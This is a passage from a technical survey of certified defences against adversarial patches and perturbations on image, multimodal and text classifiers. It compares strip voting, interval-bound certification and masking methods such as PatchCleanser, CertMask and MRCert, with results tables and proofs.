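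*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers inputs that combine text and an image. The attacker may replace a few text tokens and also change the image by a limited L2 distance. Separate certificates for the text and the image do not guarantee robustness when both are attacked. Suppose a label has 75% of the vote, and the worst attack on either part alone lowers that by 20 points. Either attack alone leaves the label with a 55% majority, but both together might leave it with only 35%.

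Delattre and colleagues randomise the tokens, add Gaussian noise to the image, and calculate the worst case for both at once. Like Lee and colleagues, they rank the noisy copies by how much the attack changes their likelihood. With discrete noise alone, many copies tie, and the calculation may have to split a tied group. The Gaussian noise breaks the ties, so a single threshold matches the observed vote share exactly. The method then takes the worst result over all permitted token changes.

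One of their tests uses memes in which the picture and the caption are each harmless but the combination is not. The baseline they compared against, which hides random parts of both, certified none of these memes, whatever share of the input it left visible. Probably too few of the partly hidden copies kept enough of both the picture and the caption to reveal the problem.

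## Square patches, certified by interval bounds and by strip voting

Early defences against patches tried to find the patch and neutralise it, with no proof that this would always work. Chiang and colleagues tested both local gradient smoothing, the pixel-damping defence described earlier, and digital watermarking on ImageNet. Watermarking blanks out regions where the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels.

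The standard attack adjusts the patch in the direction that most increases the loss, but calculates that direction as if there were no defence. For the smoothing defence, Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing in the calculation. The watermarking defence blanks out a region, which has no useful gradient, so they ran it as usual but ignored it when calculating the direction.

| Defence | Patch | Accuracy, standard attack | Accuracy, adapted attack |
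|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42×42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60×60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42×42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60×60 | 45% | 5% |

These attacks could place the patch only in the corners of the image, so an attacker who could place it anywhere might do even more damage.

Digital watermarking was more accurate on CIFAR-10 against 5×5 patches from the standard attack (59.3%) than on unaltered images (45.3%). The defence always blanks out some region, so when there is no patch, it removes part of the object. The adapted attack reduced its accuracy to 15.6%.

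### Interval bounds for every position

Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certificate against patches. They run interval bound propagation on the box for each patch position and, for each rival class, keep the smallest lower bound on the margin across positions. If these bounds are all positive, the image is certified.

A 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image takes 784 such runs. That is affordable for testing a finished network but very slow for training, which needs the bounds for every image many times over. Chiang and colleagues therefore tried two cheaper training schemes:

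- Random-patch training computes the bounds for a few random positions.
- Guided-patch training uses a second network, a U-net, to predict the margin for every position and class. It then picks one position per class, favouring those with low predicted margins, and computes the real bounds there. The U-net learns from the difference between its predictions and these bounds.

The guided scheme works with so few positions because each rival class's margin is lowest at just one position, so at most ten positions determine the result on CIFAR-10. Neither shortcut weakens the final certificate, since the verifier still checks every position after training.

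| Training for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| One random position | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| Ten random positions | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Ten guided positions | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| Larger network, cheaper training | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

For the same network, training on all positions gives the best certified accuracy. But the schemes that need less compute make it practical to train a larger network, which reaches even higher certified accuracy. Training that larger network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days.

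Chiang and colleagues also tried merging the intervals of 16 neighbouring positions after the first layer, so that later layers had fewer intervals to process. For 5×5 patches on MNIST, this cut training time from 16.3 to 10.2 hours but lowered certified accuracy from 59.7% to 38.3%, because the merged intervals allow changes that no single patch could make.

The low scores on CIFAR-10 are due more to lost clean accuracy than to loose bounds. Averaged over three networks, certified accuracy against 5×5 patches was 24.9%, and an attack on 400 images left 29.1% correctly classified, so loose bounds account for at most about four points. The large network, with 17 million parameters, reaches about 89% clean accuracy, apparently with ordinary training, but only 47.8% after training for certification.

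The certificates extend to some other shapes. A network trained on 5×5 squares had a certified accuracy of 30.3% on CIFAR-10 against those squares and 29.0% against straight lines of 25 pixels. On MNIST, certified accuracy fell from 59.7% against the squares to 32.4% against the lines, perhaps because a long line can cross several strokes of a digit.

### Patches and uniform changes in the same network

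Adding up the widths of the input intervals gives a crude comparison between a patch and a uniform change. A 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10 lets 75 numbers range from 0 to 1, for a total of 75. A uniform change gives each of the 3,072 numbers an interval of width 2ε, for a total of 6,144ε. The totals are equal when ε is about 3.1/255, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1.

If a neuron reads the whole image with weights of equal size, its interval is equally wide in both cases. In a convolutional network, the patch's effect is much more concentrated. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a 5×5 patch affects first-layer neurons at only 49 of the 1,024 positions. At nine of these, the patch covers the whole filter, and the neurons' intervals are 41 times as wide as under the uniform change. Most of these neurons' ReLUs will probably be unstable, while neurons at the 975 positions the patch doesn't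 affect have exact values.

The patch's total width falls between those of the uniform changes of 2/255 and 8/255 that researchers usually test, but certified accuracy against it is 30.3%, lower than the 35.5% that CNN-7 reached at 8/255. Training methods improved a lot between the two results, so the comparison doesn't show that patches are harder for interval bounds.

In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021) found that a proof for uniform changes can be reused for much of a patch proof. A 2×2 patch has 729 possible positions on an MNIST image, and none of the resulting perturbation sets lies inside a uniform one with a small ε. However, their intervals may lie inside the uniform ones at a later layer. If a neuron takes all 784 pixels as input with weights of size w, a 2×2 patch can shift its value by at most 4w, while a uniform change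 of 0.1 can shift it by up to 78w if no pixel is close to 0 or 1.

Fischer and colleagues first look for the largest uniform change they can prove safe, and store a box around the values it produces at a hidden layer. If necessary, they shrink the box until they can prove everything in it leads to the right label. They then run each patch position as far as that layer. If its values lie inside the stored box, the position is safe and the verifier can stop.

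In a test with a five-layer MNIST network and ε = 0.1, the uniform intervals contained the intervals of 61.4% of the patches after the first layer and 82.7% after the fifth. On networks with seven layers of 200 neurons, the stored box at the second layer contained 85.6% of the patches for MNIST but only 27.1% for CIFAR-10. Fischer and colleagues expect less benefit in convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on only a small area of the input until the later layers.

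### A few scattered pixels

Chiang and colleagues also reported preliminary results for scattered pixels. They used the top-t rule in the first layer and ordinary interval bounds in later layers. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of randomized ablation.

| Method | MNIST, 1 pixel | MNIST, 4 pixels | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 96.0% | 90.8% | 40.0% | 31.2% |
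| Randomized ablation | 90.3% | 79.1% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

On MNIST, certified accuracy against four scattered pixels was almost as high as the 91.5% against 2×2 patches, although there are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels and only 729 places for the patch. Against ten scattered pixels, interval bounds still certified 86.8% of images, compared with 29.2% for ablation.

The interval results come from fully connected networks. Convolutional networks did much worse, with 75.9% instead of 90.8% for four pixels on MNIST, even after Chiang and colleagues enlarged the first filters from 3×3 to 11×11. A 3×3 filter on a greyscale image covers nine pixels, so an attacker who can change nine pixels can replace the entire input of any one neuron in that layer. Interval bounds treat the neurons separately and let them all reach their worst values together, as if the attacker controlled the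 entire image. A larger filter delays this problem because the pixels the attacker can change are then only a small part of each neuron's input.

### Voting over strips

Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Levine and Feizi solved this problem the same year by adapting ablation to patches, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their classifier shows the base model one vertical strip of the image at a time and hides the rest. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 strips of width s, one for each starting column, because strips that run past the right edge continue on the left. The base model votes on each strip, and the classifier returns the label with the most votes.

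A patch of width m touches m + s − 1 strips, so with m = 5 and s = 4 it touches eight of the 32. In the worst case, all eight voted for the winner and the attacker switches them to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead above 16 therefore certifies the prediction. For example, a vote of 22 to 5 is certified, but this proof does not cover a vote of 22 to 8.

There are only 32 strips, so the votes can be counted exactly. When Levine and Feizi estimated the vote from randomly drawn strips, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.4% to 50.4%. Sampling adds some uncertainty, and the estimate also treats all votes not won by the leading class as votes for a single rival.

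| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds: certified, clean | Strip voting: certified, clean |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5×5 | 60.4%, 92.0% | 52.4%, 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 30.3%, 47.8% | 57.6%, 83.8% |
| ImageNet, 42×42 | no result | 13.9%, 44.6% |

Compared with interval bounds, strip voting almost doubled certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, raised clean accuracy by 36 percentage points, and cut training from 15.4 GPU-hours to 2.5. Its proof uses only the votes, so the base model can be a standard deep network, and a verifier doesn't have to bound it.

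On MNIST, interval bounds still gave higher certified accuracy than strip voting. Many strips of an MNIST image are completely black and contain no information about the digit. Levine and Feizi therefore let the base model abstain when no class scores above a threshold, and vote for several classes when more than one does. This rule raised the best certified accuracy on their MNIST validation images from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10 it changed certified accuracy by less than a percentage point, probably because strips of photographs are rarely blank.

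### How much contiguity helps

Randomized ablation can also certify against a 5×5 patch by treating it as 25 arbitrary pixels. However, even a unanimous vote can be certified only if those pixels affect less than half of the votes, so ablation can show the base model at most 27 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels. A strip of width 4 shows 128 pixels, and the patch overlaps only a quarter of the strips. To limit 25 scattered pixels to a quarter of the votes, ablation could show only 11 pixels.

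The difference in certified accuracy is just as large. Randomized ablation certified 13.3% of CIFAR-10 images against changes to any 25 pixels when it left 25 pixels visible to the classifier, and none when it left 50 visible.

Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks instead of strips. An m×m patch touches (m + s − 1)² of the s×s blocks, so a 5×5 patch touches 256 of the 1,024 blocks of size 12×12, again a quarter. Each block shows 144 pixels, slightly more than a strip, but the best certified accuracy on validation images was 56.1% for blocks and 58.1% for strips, and blocks took about 28 times as long. On MNIST, strips led by nine points. Strips may be easier to recognise than blocks because they span the full height of the image.

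Because each strip spans the full height of the image, the number of strips an altered area touches depends only on the area's width. A certificate for 5×5 patches therefore also covers any change to five adjacent columns, which contain 160 pixels. It also covers any two single pixels, since each pixel touches only four strips of width 4. But eight pixels spaced four columns apart touch all 32 strips and can overturn the vote. A horizontal line one pixel high across the whole image also touches every strip.

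Strip voting gives no guarantee against uniform changes. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy under a uniform attack was somewhat lower than an ordinary network's.

### Wider strips and closer counts

Wider strips are easier to classify, but a patch touches more of them. The table gives validation results for 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. (If a tie would go to the rival, the winner needs one more vote than the table shows.)

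| Strip width | Strips touched, of 32 | Lead needed | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Certified accuracy falls quite slowly, considering how strict the requirement becomes. At width 11 the vote has to be almost unanimous, and it still is for 45% of the images. The best width hardly depended on patch size, so a single trained model can defend against patches of several sizes.

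The rule of twice the number of touched strips is often too cautious, because it assumes that every touched strip voted for the winner. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer check that some later defences use. For each patch position, it looks at how the touched strips actually voted.

Suppose A beats B by 23 votes to 9 and a patch touches eight neighbouring strips. A's lead of 14 is too small for the simple rule. But if B's nine votes are evenly spaced, any eight neighbouring strips include at least two of them. The attacker can then take at most six votes from A, which leaves A ahead by 17 to 15. If B's votes are all next to each other, some patch position touches eight of A's votes, and neither rule certifies A.

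Zhou and colleagues extend strip voting to systems that return the top k labels, such as a shopping app that shows several matching products. Earlier methods compared the correct label with each rival separately, so they counted the same attacker-controlled votes toward several rivals. In one of their examples, a panda gets nine votes and a cat and a dog get four each, and the patch controls three of the panda's votes. The panda keeps six, and either rival could reach seven by taking all three, so the earlier methods certify only that the panda stays in the top three. But raising both rivals to six would take four votes and the attacker controls only three, so the panda stays in the top two.

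This matters most for large patches. On a 224×224 ImageNet image, a 96×96 patch touches 114 of the 224 strips of width 19. The attacker then controls more than half of the votes, so no single label can be safe, but the attacker may still have too few votes to raise several rivals above the true label. At this patch size, the method of Zhou and colleagues retains a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, whereas the earlier PatchGuard certifies no images.

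### Vision transformers as the base model

The certified accuracy of 13.9% on ImageNet left a lot of room for a better base model. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers called a token, and exchanges information among all the tokens at every layer. A convolutional network combines distant parts of the image only gradually, and it has to process the hidden area as well. The transformer can leave out the tokens for hidden squares, which saves most of the computation.

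*Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a training scheme in which the network learns to classify an image and reconstruct hidden parts of it at the same time. The network is first given about 60% of the image and reconstructs the whole, then is given 30% and reconstructs 60%, and finally is given a single strip and reconstructs 30%.

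The table gives ImageNet results for 32×32 patches, which cover 2% of the image. ViT-B is a transformer with 86 million parameters.

| Experiment | Base model and strip width | Clean | Certified | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues | ResNet-50, 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| Salman and colleagues | ViT-B, 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| Salman and colleagues | ViT-B, 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
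| Salman and colleagues | ViT-B, 19, every tenth strip | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNeXt-101, 37 | 74.9% | 36.7% | 567.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-B, 37 | 74.7% | 31.9% | 136.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | ViT-B with new training, 37 | 78.6% | 41.7% | 40.5 |

Salman and colleagues attribute their improvement to the transformer's natural ability to handle mostly hidden images. The results of Chen and colleagues make this less certain, because their ordinary ViT-B certified fewer images than ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network of about the same size, and only the new training put the transformer ahead. Salman and colleagues also found that convolutional networks overfit badly to the strips, which explains part of the weak early results. Stopping the training earlier improved the certified accuracy of Levine and Feizi's ResNet-50 by nearly ten points. The transformer's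 speed advantage is much clearer.

Using only every tenth strip makes the classifier about ten times faster, but the loss in certified accuracy depends on the patch size. A 32×32 patch touches 50 neighbouring strips of width 19, of which exactly five remain. A 23×23 patch touches 41, of which up to five remain, so the attacker can control as many votes with the smaller patch as with the larger one. Certified accuracy is therefore 36.9% for both sizes. With all the strips, it would be 43.8% for the smaller patch and 38.3% for the larger.

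On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues reached 93.5% clean accuracy and certified 76.4% of images against 4×4 patches. In Salman and colleagues' reproduction, Levine and Feizi's method reached 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 56.2%. Both transformer papers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, so some of this gain comes from the extra data.

### The cost in clean accuracy, and what came next

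Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier labelled only 44.6% of unaltered images correctly, about 30 points below an ordinary ResNet-50. Transformers made this loss much smaller, though not as small as the papers' own comparisons suggest. Salman and colleagues compare their 73.2% with an ordinary ResNet-50's 76.1%, but an ordinary ViT-B reaches 81.8%, so strip voting lowers that network's accuracy by almost nine points. Chen and colleagues' classifier falls about three points short of the same 81.8%.

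Both methods in this section are now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues note that interval bounds can certify only low-resolution images. Strip voting, which shows the base model only a small part of the image, lost its lead to methods that hide a small part and show the rest. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) name one of these, the double-masking method PatchCleanser, as the state of the art. They report up to 13.4 points more certified accuracy with their own method, which uses a single round of masks. Vision transformers remain in use, for example as the base model in *MRCert* (2026), which uses masks instead of strips.

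## Square patches, certified by masking

Strip voting hides most of an image, while masking hides only one small region at a time. If a mask covers the entire patch, the attacker has no influence on that view. But the defender doesn't know which mask that is, and the attacker may control the classifier's answer in every other view.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solves this problem with a second round of masks. The method works with any image classifier because the proof uses only the classifier's labels for masked images.

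### Masks that cover every patch

The masks have to form a covering set, which means that at least one of them hides the whole patch wherever the attacker puts it. (The covering designs for scattered pixels follow the same principle, but there the verifier frees the pixels in each set instead of hiding them.) For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, Xiang and colleagues move the mask in steps of

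s = (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up,

and make it p + s − 1 pixels wide.

A 32×32 patch covers 2% of a 224×224 image. With k = 6, the step is 33 pixels and the mask is 64 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The first one hides columns 0 to 63, so it covers any patch that starts in columns 0 to 32. The second covers patches that start in columns 33 to 65, and so on up to column 192, the last possible start. Using the same positions for the rows gives 36 masks, and at least one of them fully covers the patch at each of its 37,249 possible positions. Each mask hides about 8% of the image.

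### Two rounds of masks

PatchCleanser chooses a label in up to three steps:

1. Classify the 36 views with one mask each. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, note the most common label. For each mask whose view got a different label, add every mask in the set as a second mask and classify the 36 resulting views. If they all get the same label, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from step 1.

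Suppose a patch on a photograph of a dog causes the classifier to label 34 of the 36 one-mask views "cat", one "dog" and one "fox". The most common label is "cat", so the method tests the other two views. In the "dog" view, the mask covers the patch, so a second mask hides only a little more of an unaltered dog, and all 36 two-mask views get the label "dog". In the "fox" view, the patch is still visible. At least one second mask covers it and brings back the label "dog", so the two-mask views disagree and the method discards "fox".

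### Why the label cannot change

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y to every two-mask view of the original image. This includes the one-mask views, because the second mask may be the same as the first. The attacker then adds a patch, and M* is a mask that covers it. Any view that includes M* is identical to the same view of the original image, so it still gets the label y. It follows that none of the three steps can return a wrong label:

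- In step 1, all the views agree, and the view with M* has the label y, so the shared label is y.
- In step 2, some mask M passes the test. Its 36 views include the one with both M and M*, which has the label y, so the shared label is again y.
- In step 3, the method returns the most common label. If that label were wrong, M* would have been among the masks tested in step 2. All its two-mask views have the label y, so it would have passed, and the method would not have reached step 3.

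To certify an image, the verifier therefore classifies 36 views with one mask and 36·35/2 = 630 views with two different masks, 666 in total. It doesn't have to consider what the patch looks like, because the certificate holds for any pixel values. A 32×32 colour patch contains 3,072 such values, as many as a whole CIFAR-10 image.

When the first-round views of an attacked image disagree a lot, the method may have to classify all 666 views to choose a label. Xiang and colleagues also describe a faster rule with the same certificate. It takes two masks whose views got different labels and classifies the view with both masks. If the result matches the second mask's label, the first mask drops out. Otherwise, the second one does. M* never drops out, because every view that includes it has the label y. Each comparison removes one mask, so 71 views are always enough. The faster rule has slightly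 lower clean accuracy, because a wrong label needs to win only a few comparisons instead of staying the same under all 36 second masks.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives results for a ViT-B vision transformer with 36 masks. Without any defence, its clean accuracy is 84.8%.

| Patch, share of the image | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| 2% (32×32) | 83.9% | 62.1% |
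| 3% | 83.8% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64×64) | above 80% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112×112) | above 80% | 20.5% |

The best strip-voting result for 32×32 patches in the previous section, from Chen and colleagues, was 78.6% clean and 41.7% certified accuracy with a transformer of the same size. PatchCleanser also beats that result with a ResNet, an ordinary convolutional network, reaching 81.6% clean and 53.0% certified accuracy.

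The certified accuracy is probably not far below the true robust accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser certified 63.6% and correctly classified 69.9% under the strongest attack that Xiang and colleagues tried. The same attack made the undefended network misclassify every image.

Some images have no certificate because a mask, or the patch itself, can hide the object. Certified accuracy is generally higher for larger objects, but it also depends on the class. It is 100% for hamsters and 4% for the Appenzeller, a dog breed.

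Training on partly masked images raised a ResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.4% to 78.8% against patches covering 2.4% of the image. For the transformer on ImageNet, it added less than three percentage points.

The main drawback is computation time. With 36 masks, the transformer took 672 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as without the defence. With only four masks it took 79 milliseconds, but each mask must be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the image. Certified accuracy fell to 44.3%, while clean accuracy was still 82.7%.

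### Why masking preserves clean accuracy

Strip voting needs narrow strips so that a patch touches fewer than half of them, but narrow strips are harder to classify. PatchCleanser needs only one view that hides the patch completely, because its second round of masking can identify that view. A 32×32 patch can be at least partly visible in the other 35 of the 36 one-mask views. Each view can therefore show 92% of the image, compared with 8% for a strip 19 pixels wide.

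On most clean images, the one-mask views agree and the method returns their shared label. If a mask hides something important and changes the label of one view, the method returns that label only if it stays the same under every second mask. Certification is much stricter, because one wrong label among the 666 views is enough to prevent it. This is why certified accuracy for 32×32 patches is 22 points below clean accuracy.

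### Larger patches, two patches and scattered pixels

The proof fails if the patch is even slightly larger than the defender assumed. With masks for 32×32 patches, a patch 33 pixels wide can start in column 32. The first mask then misses the patch's last column and the second misses its first, so no mask covers the whole patch. The attacker may then be able to influence every view.

Defenders can allow for this by overestimating the patch size. When Xiang and colleagues used masks sized for patches with four times the true area, clean accuracy hardly changed. Certified accuracy fell but stayed well above that of the earlier defences they compared.

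If the patch can be any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image, the attacker has thousands of shapes to choose from, but each fits inside at least one of six larger rectangles, so masks that cover those six are enough. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square.

For two patches, the defence uses pairs of masks where it previously used single masks. The verifier must then check every view with up to four masks. With 36 masks that makes 66,711 views, about 100 times as many as for one patch. Splitting the altered area into two also made it harder to certify. On 500 images per dataset, certified accuracy was as follows:

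| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 2% of the image | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares, 1% each | 45.8% | 76.6% |

This method is much weaker against scattered pixels. An attacker who may change any 1,024 pixels, as many as in a 32×32 patch, can alter one pixel in every 7×7 block of the image. A single rectangular mask would have to hide almost the whole image to cover them all.

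The masks could instead be sets of scattered pixels, but the number needed grows very quickly with the number of pixels they must cover. If each mask hides 8% of the pixels, covering every possible set of five pixels takes at least 276,000 masks, which gives about 38 billion pairs to check. Hiding more pixels per mask would reduce the number of masks but make the masked images harder to classify.

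### CertMask and its single round

Lyu and colleagues propose CertMask, which omits the second round. It places the masks so that exactly k of them cover any patch, with k = 6 in the main tests. If all the one-mask views agree, it returns their label. If they disagree and some label appears exactly k times, it returns that label as the certified prediction. Otherwise it returns the most common label. For 2% patches on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser with the same type of transformer.

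The rule would work if every view that showed the patch always received the same wrong label. Exactly six views would then keep the correct label. But an attacker may choose to change the labels of fewer views. Lyu and colleagues prove four theorems about how masks cover a patch and how many are needed, but none about whether the voting rule returns the correct label.

Their formula gives 1,176 masks for this setting. Suppose the image shows a dog. Six views hide the patch and get the label "dog", and the attacker may control the other 1,170. There are at least two ways to make the rule fail:

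- Change exactly six views to "cat" and leave the rest alone. "Cat" then appears exactly six times, so the rule returns it as the certified prediction, although 1,170 views say "dog".
- Change 1,169 views to "cat" and leave one alone. "Dog" then appears seven times, no label appears exactly six times, and the rule returns "cat" as the most common label.

CertMask's voting rule therefore does not withstand the views that the attacker controls. A real patch may be unable to control the label of each view separately, since it looks the same in all of them, but a certificate has to rule this out. Correct labels on the masked views of the original image don't rule it out, because a classifier could label all those views correctly and still output "cat" whenever a certain pattern appears together with a mask in one of six places.

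Changing the voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the six views whose masks cover one corner of the image are labeled "cat" and all the others are labeled "dog". The image could show a dog, with a patch elsewhere that changed the labels of those six views, or a cat, with a patch in that corner that changed the labels of all the others. The labels are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these labels can always be right. A second round of masking distinguishes the two cases. If the patch is in the corner, the "cat" views keep their label under every second mask. If it is elsewhere, some second mask covers it and changes "cat" back to "dog".

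The 75.5% therefore should not count as a certified accuracy comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues do not state how they checked whether an image was certified, and their results for different values of k suggest that the check did not account for these attacks. For 3% patches, they report the highest robust accuracy, 78.6%, at k = 1, where an attacker would need to change the label of only one view.

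The single round does not necessarily save computation either. CertMask uses 1,176 views, while PatchCleanser uses at most 666, and only 36 when the first-round predictions agree.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

One round of masking is enough if the defence may raise an alarm instead of returning a label. A simple version compares the label of the unmasked image with the labels of the one-mask views and raises an alarm if any differ. Suppose all these labels are correct for the original image. If a patch changes the label of the unmasked image, the view whose mask covers the patch still gets the correct label, so the two labels differ and the defence raises an alarm. To certify an image, the verifier checks 37 labels instead of 666.

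Xiang and colleagues compared PatchCleanser with Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence that raises an alarm when it detects an attack. With the same masks and 2% patches on ImageNet, Minority Reports reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3%. Its certification guarantees that an attacker cannot cause a wrong label without setting off the alarm, which is weaker than guaranteeing the correct label. Minority Reports can also trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. At a clean accuracy of about 84%, both methods had a certified accuracy of around 60%.

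An attacker can also set off the alarm on purpose. This may be acceptable if a person can look at the image, but a driverless car with nobody to take over still has to decide what to do.

### Images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system may receive images that already carry a patch. A certificate for a received image can still be useful if it shows that no further patch could change the defence's prediction. If the received image has one patch, the clean image differs from it only in that region, so restoring the clean image also counts as adding a patch. The certificate therefore proves that the clean image would get the same label.

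To use PatchCleanser this way, the system can check whether every two-mask view gets the same label as the unmasked received image. *MRCert* proves that this check always fails on the images where it would be most useful. Suppose the clean image passes the check, and a patch then changes the classifier's label for the unmasked image. The view with M* is the same as before the attack, so it keeps the original label, which no longer matches the unmasked image's label. PatchCleanser still recovers the correct label but cannot certify it.

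The proof relies on the label of the unmasked image, which PatchCleanser's decision rule does not use. A check that only required the masked views to agree with each other could in principle pass on an attacked image, but only if the patch stopped working whenever a mask hid any other part of the image, which seems unlikely for a strong attack.

MRCert uses more masks to get around the problem. It returns a label from the first of these conditions that holds:

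1. All two-mask views have the same label as the unmasked image. Return that label.
2. There is one mask whose view keeps its label when any two further masks are added. Return the label of that view.
3. There are two masks whose combined view keeps its label when any two further masks are added. Return the label of that view.

If none of these cases holds, MRCert returns the label of the unmasked image. In the first case, it certifies the prediction if all three-mask views also agree with the unmasked image. In the second case, certification requires a mask whose view keeps its label under any three further masks.

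The extra masks allow for two patches, the one already in the image and a hypothetical second one. Suppose the received image is certified under the second case with a mask M₁. If an attacker adds another patch, some mask M₂ covers it. Every view with at most four masks that includes both M₁ and M₂ then keeps the certified label. Each of the three conditions involves at least one such view, so none of them can return a different label. The third condition also has to hold for M₁ and M₂, so MRCert never falls back on the unmasked image.

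If the classifier correctly labels every view of a clean image with up to four masks applied, MRCert is guaranteed to return the correct label and a certificate after any single-patch attack. The last column of the table gives the share of ImageNet images that meet this condition, or the equivalent condition for strip voting. PatchCURE is a later, more efficient version of PatchCleanser.

| Patch and method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified again after any attack |
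|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16, strip voting | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| 16×16, PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible |
| 16×16, MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32×32, strip voting | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| 32×32, PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible |
| 32×32, MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

Strip voting can certify patched images because a large enough lead in the received image's vote rules out any further change. MRCert has much higher clean accuracy, but for 32×32 patches its ordinary certified accuracy is almost 14 points below PatchCURE's.

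*MRCert* also reports an actual attack on 500 ImageNet images. With 32×32 patches, the attack changed every correct answer the base classifier had given. PatchCURE recovered the correct label for 62.2% of the patched images but certified none of them. MRCert recovered 49.0%, and correctly labelled and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for getting the most labels right, while MRCert can be used to identify labels the patch has not affected.

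This guarantee assumes that the received image is either clean or a clean image with one permitted patch added. Even then, the certified label may be wrong, because the defence may mislabel the clean image too.

### Several labels in one image

A multi-label classifier predicts separately whether each class, such as dog, bicycle or person, is present in an image, so a patch can make it miss some objects or report others that aren't there. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) applies a single-label defence to each of these predictions separately. With PatchCleanser as the defence, this need not take much longer than defending one label, because each run of the network on a masked image produces predictions for all classes.

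The verifier counts the objects whose "yes" answers it can certify. It treats every other object in the image as missed and every uncertified "no" as a false report. This gives lower bounds on precision (the share of reported objects that are present) and recall (the share of objects in the image that the classifier reports).

These limits are often too low, because one patch can't be in two places at once. Suppose the dog and the bicycle are vulnerable only to patches in the bottom left corner, and the people only to patches near the top. None of the three has a certificate, so the simple count gives a recall of zero. But one patch can hide at most two of them, so the recall is at least one third. Jacob and colleagues therefore count the vulnerable classes at each patch position and use the highest count.

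PatchCleanser's proof can supply this information. For a patch under M*, the proof uses only views that include M*, so the class is still safe from patches that M* covers even if a view without M* gets the wrong label.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of everyday scenes, using 36 masks against patches covering up to 2% of the image. They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall.

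| Dataset | No defence, clean | PatchDEMUX, clean | PatchDEMUX, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| PASCAL VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

On MS-COCO, accounting for the patch's position raised the certified figure from 41.8% to 44.9%. If the classifier has to find at least half of the objects under any attack, its certified precision is 56.0%, compared with 51.0% from the simple count.

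Jacob and colleagues attribute much of the gap between clean and certified results to small objects, which are common in MS-COCO. If two masks hide an object completely, the classifier should output "no" for that view, so the verifier cannot certify the "yes". Smaller masks would help with some of these objects, but no defence can reliably recover an object from the remaining pixels if the patch can hide all of it.

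## Altered words in a text

A text classifier usually turns each word into a word vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Replacing a word can change all 300, just as changing a colour pixel can change its three colour values. However, the attacker must choose from a finite list of words and can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. The attacker may also be able to add words, but can't add pixels to an image of fixed size.

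### Every word may change

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let the attacker replace every word of a text with a similar one. Each word has a list of up to eight replacements, and a language model removes those that make the text much less plausible. They tested on IMDB, a dataset of film reviews that the classifier labels positive or negative. The median review has 10³¹ permitted versions.

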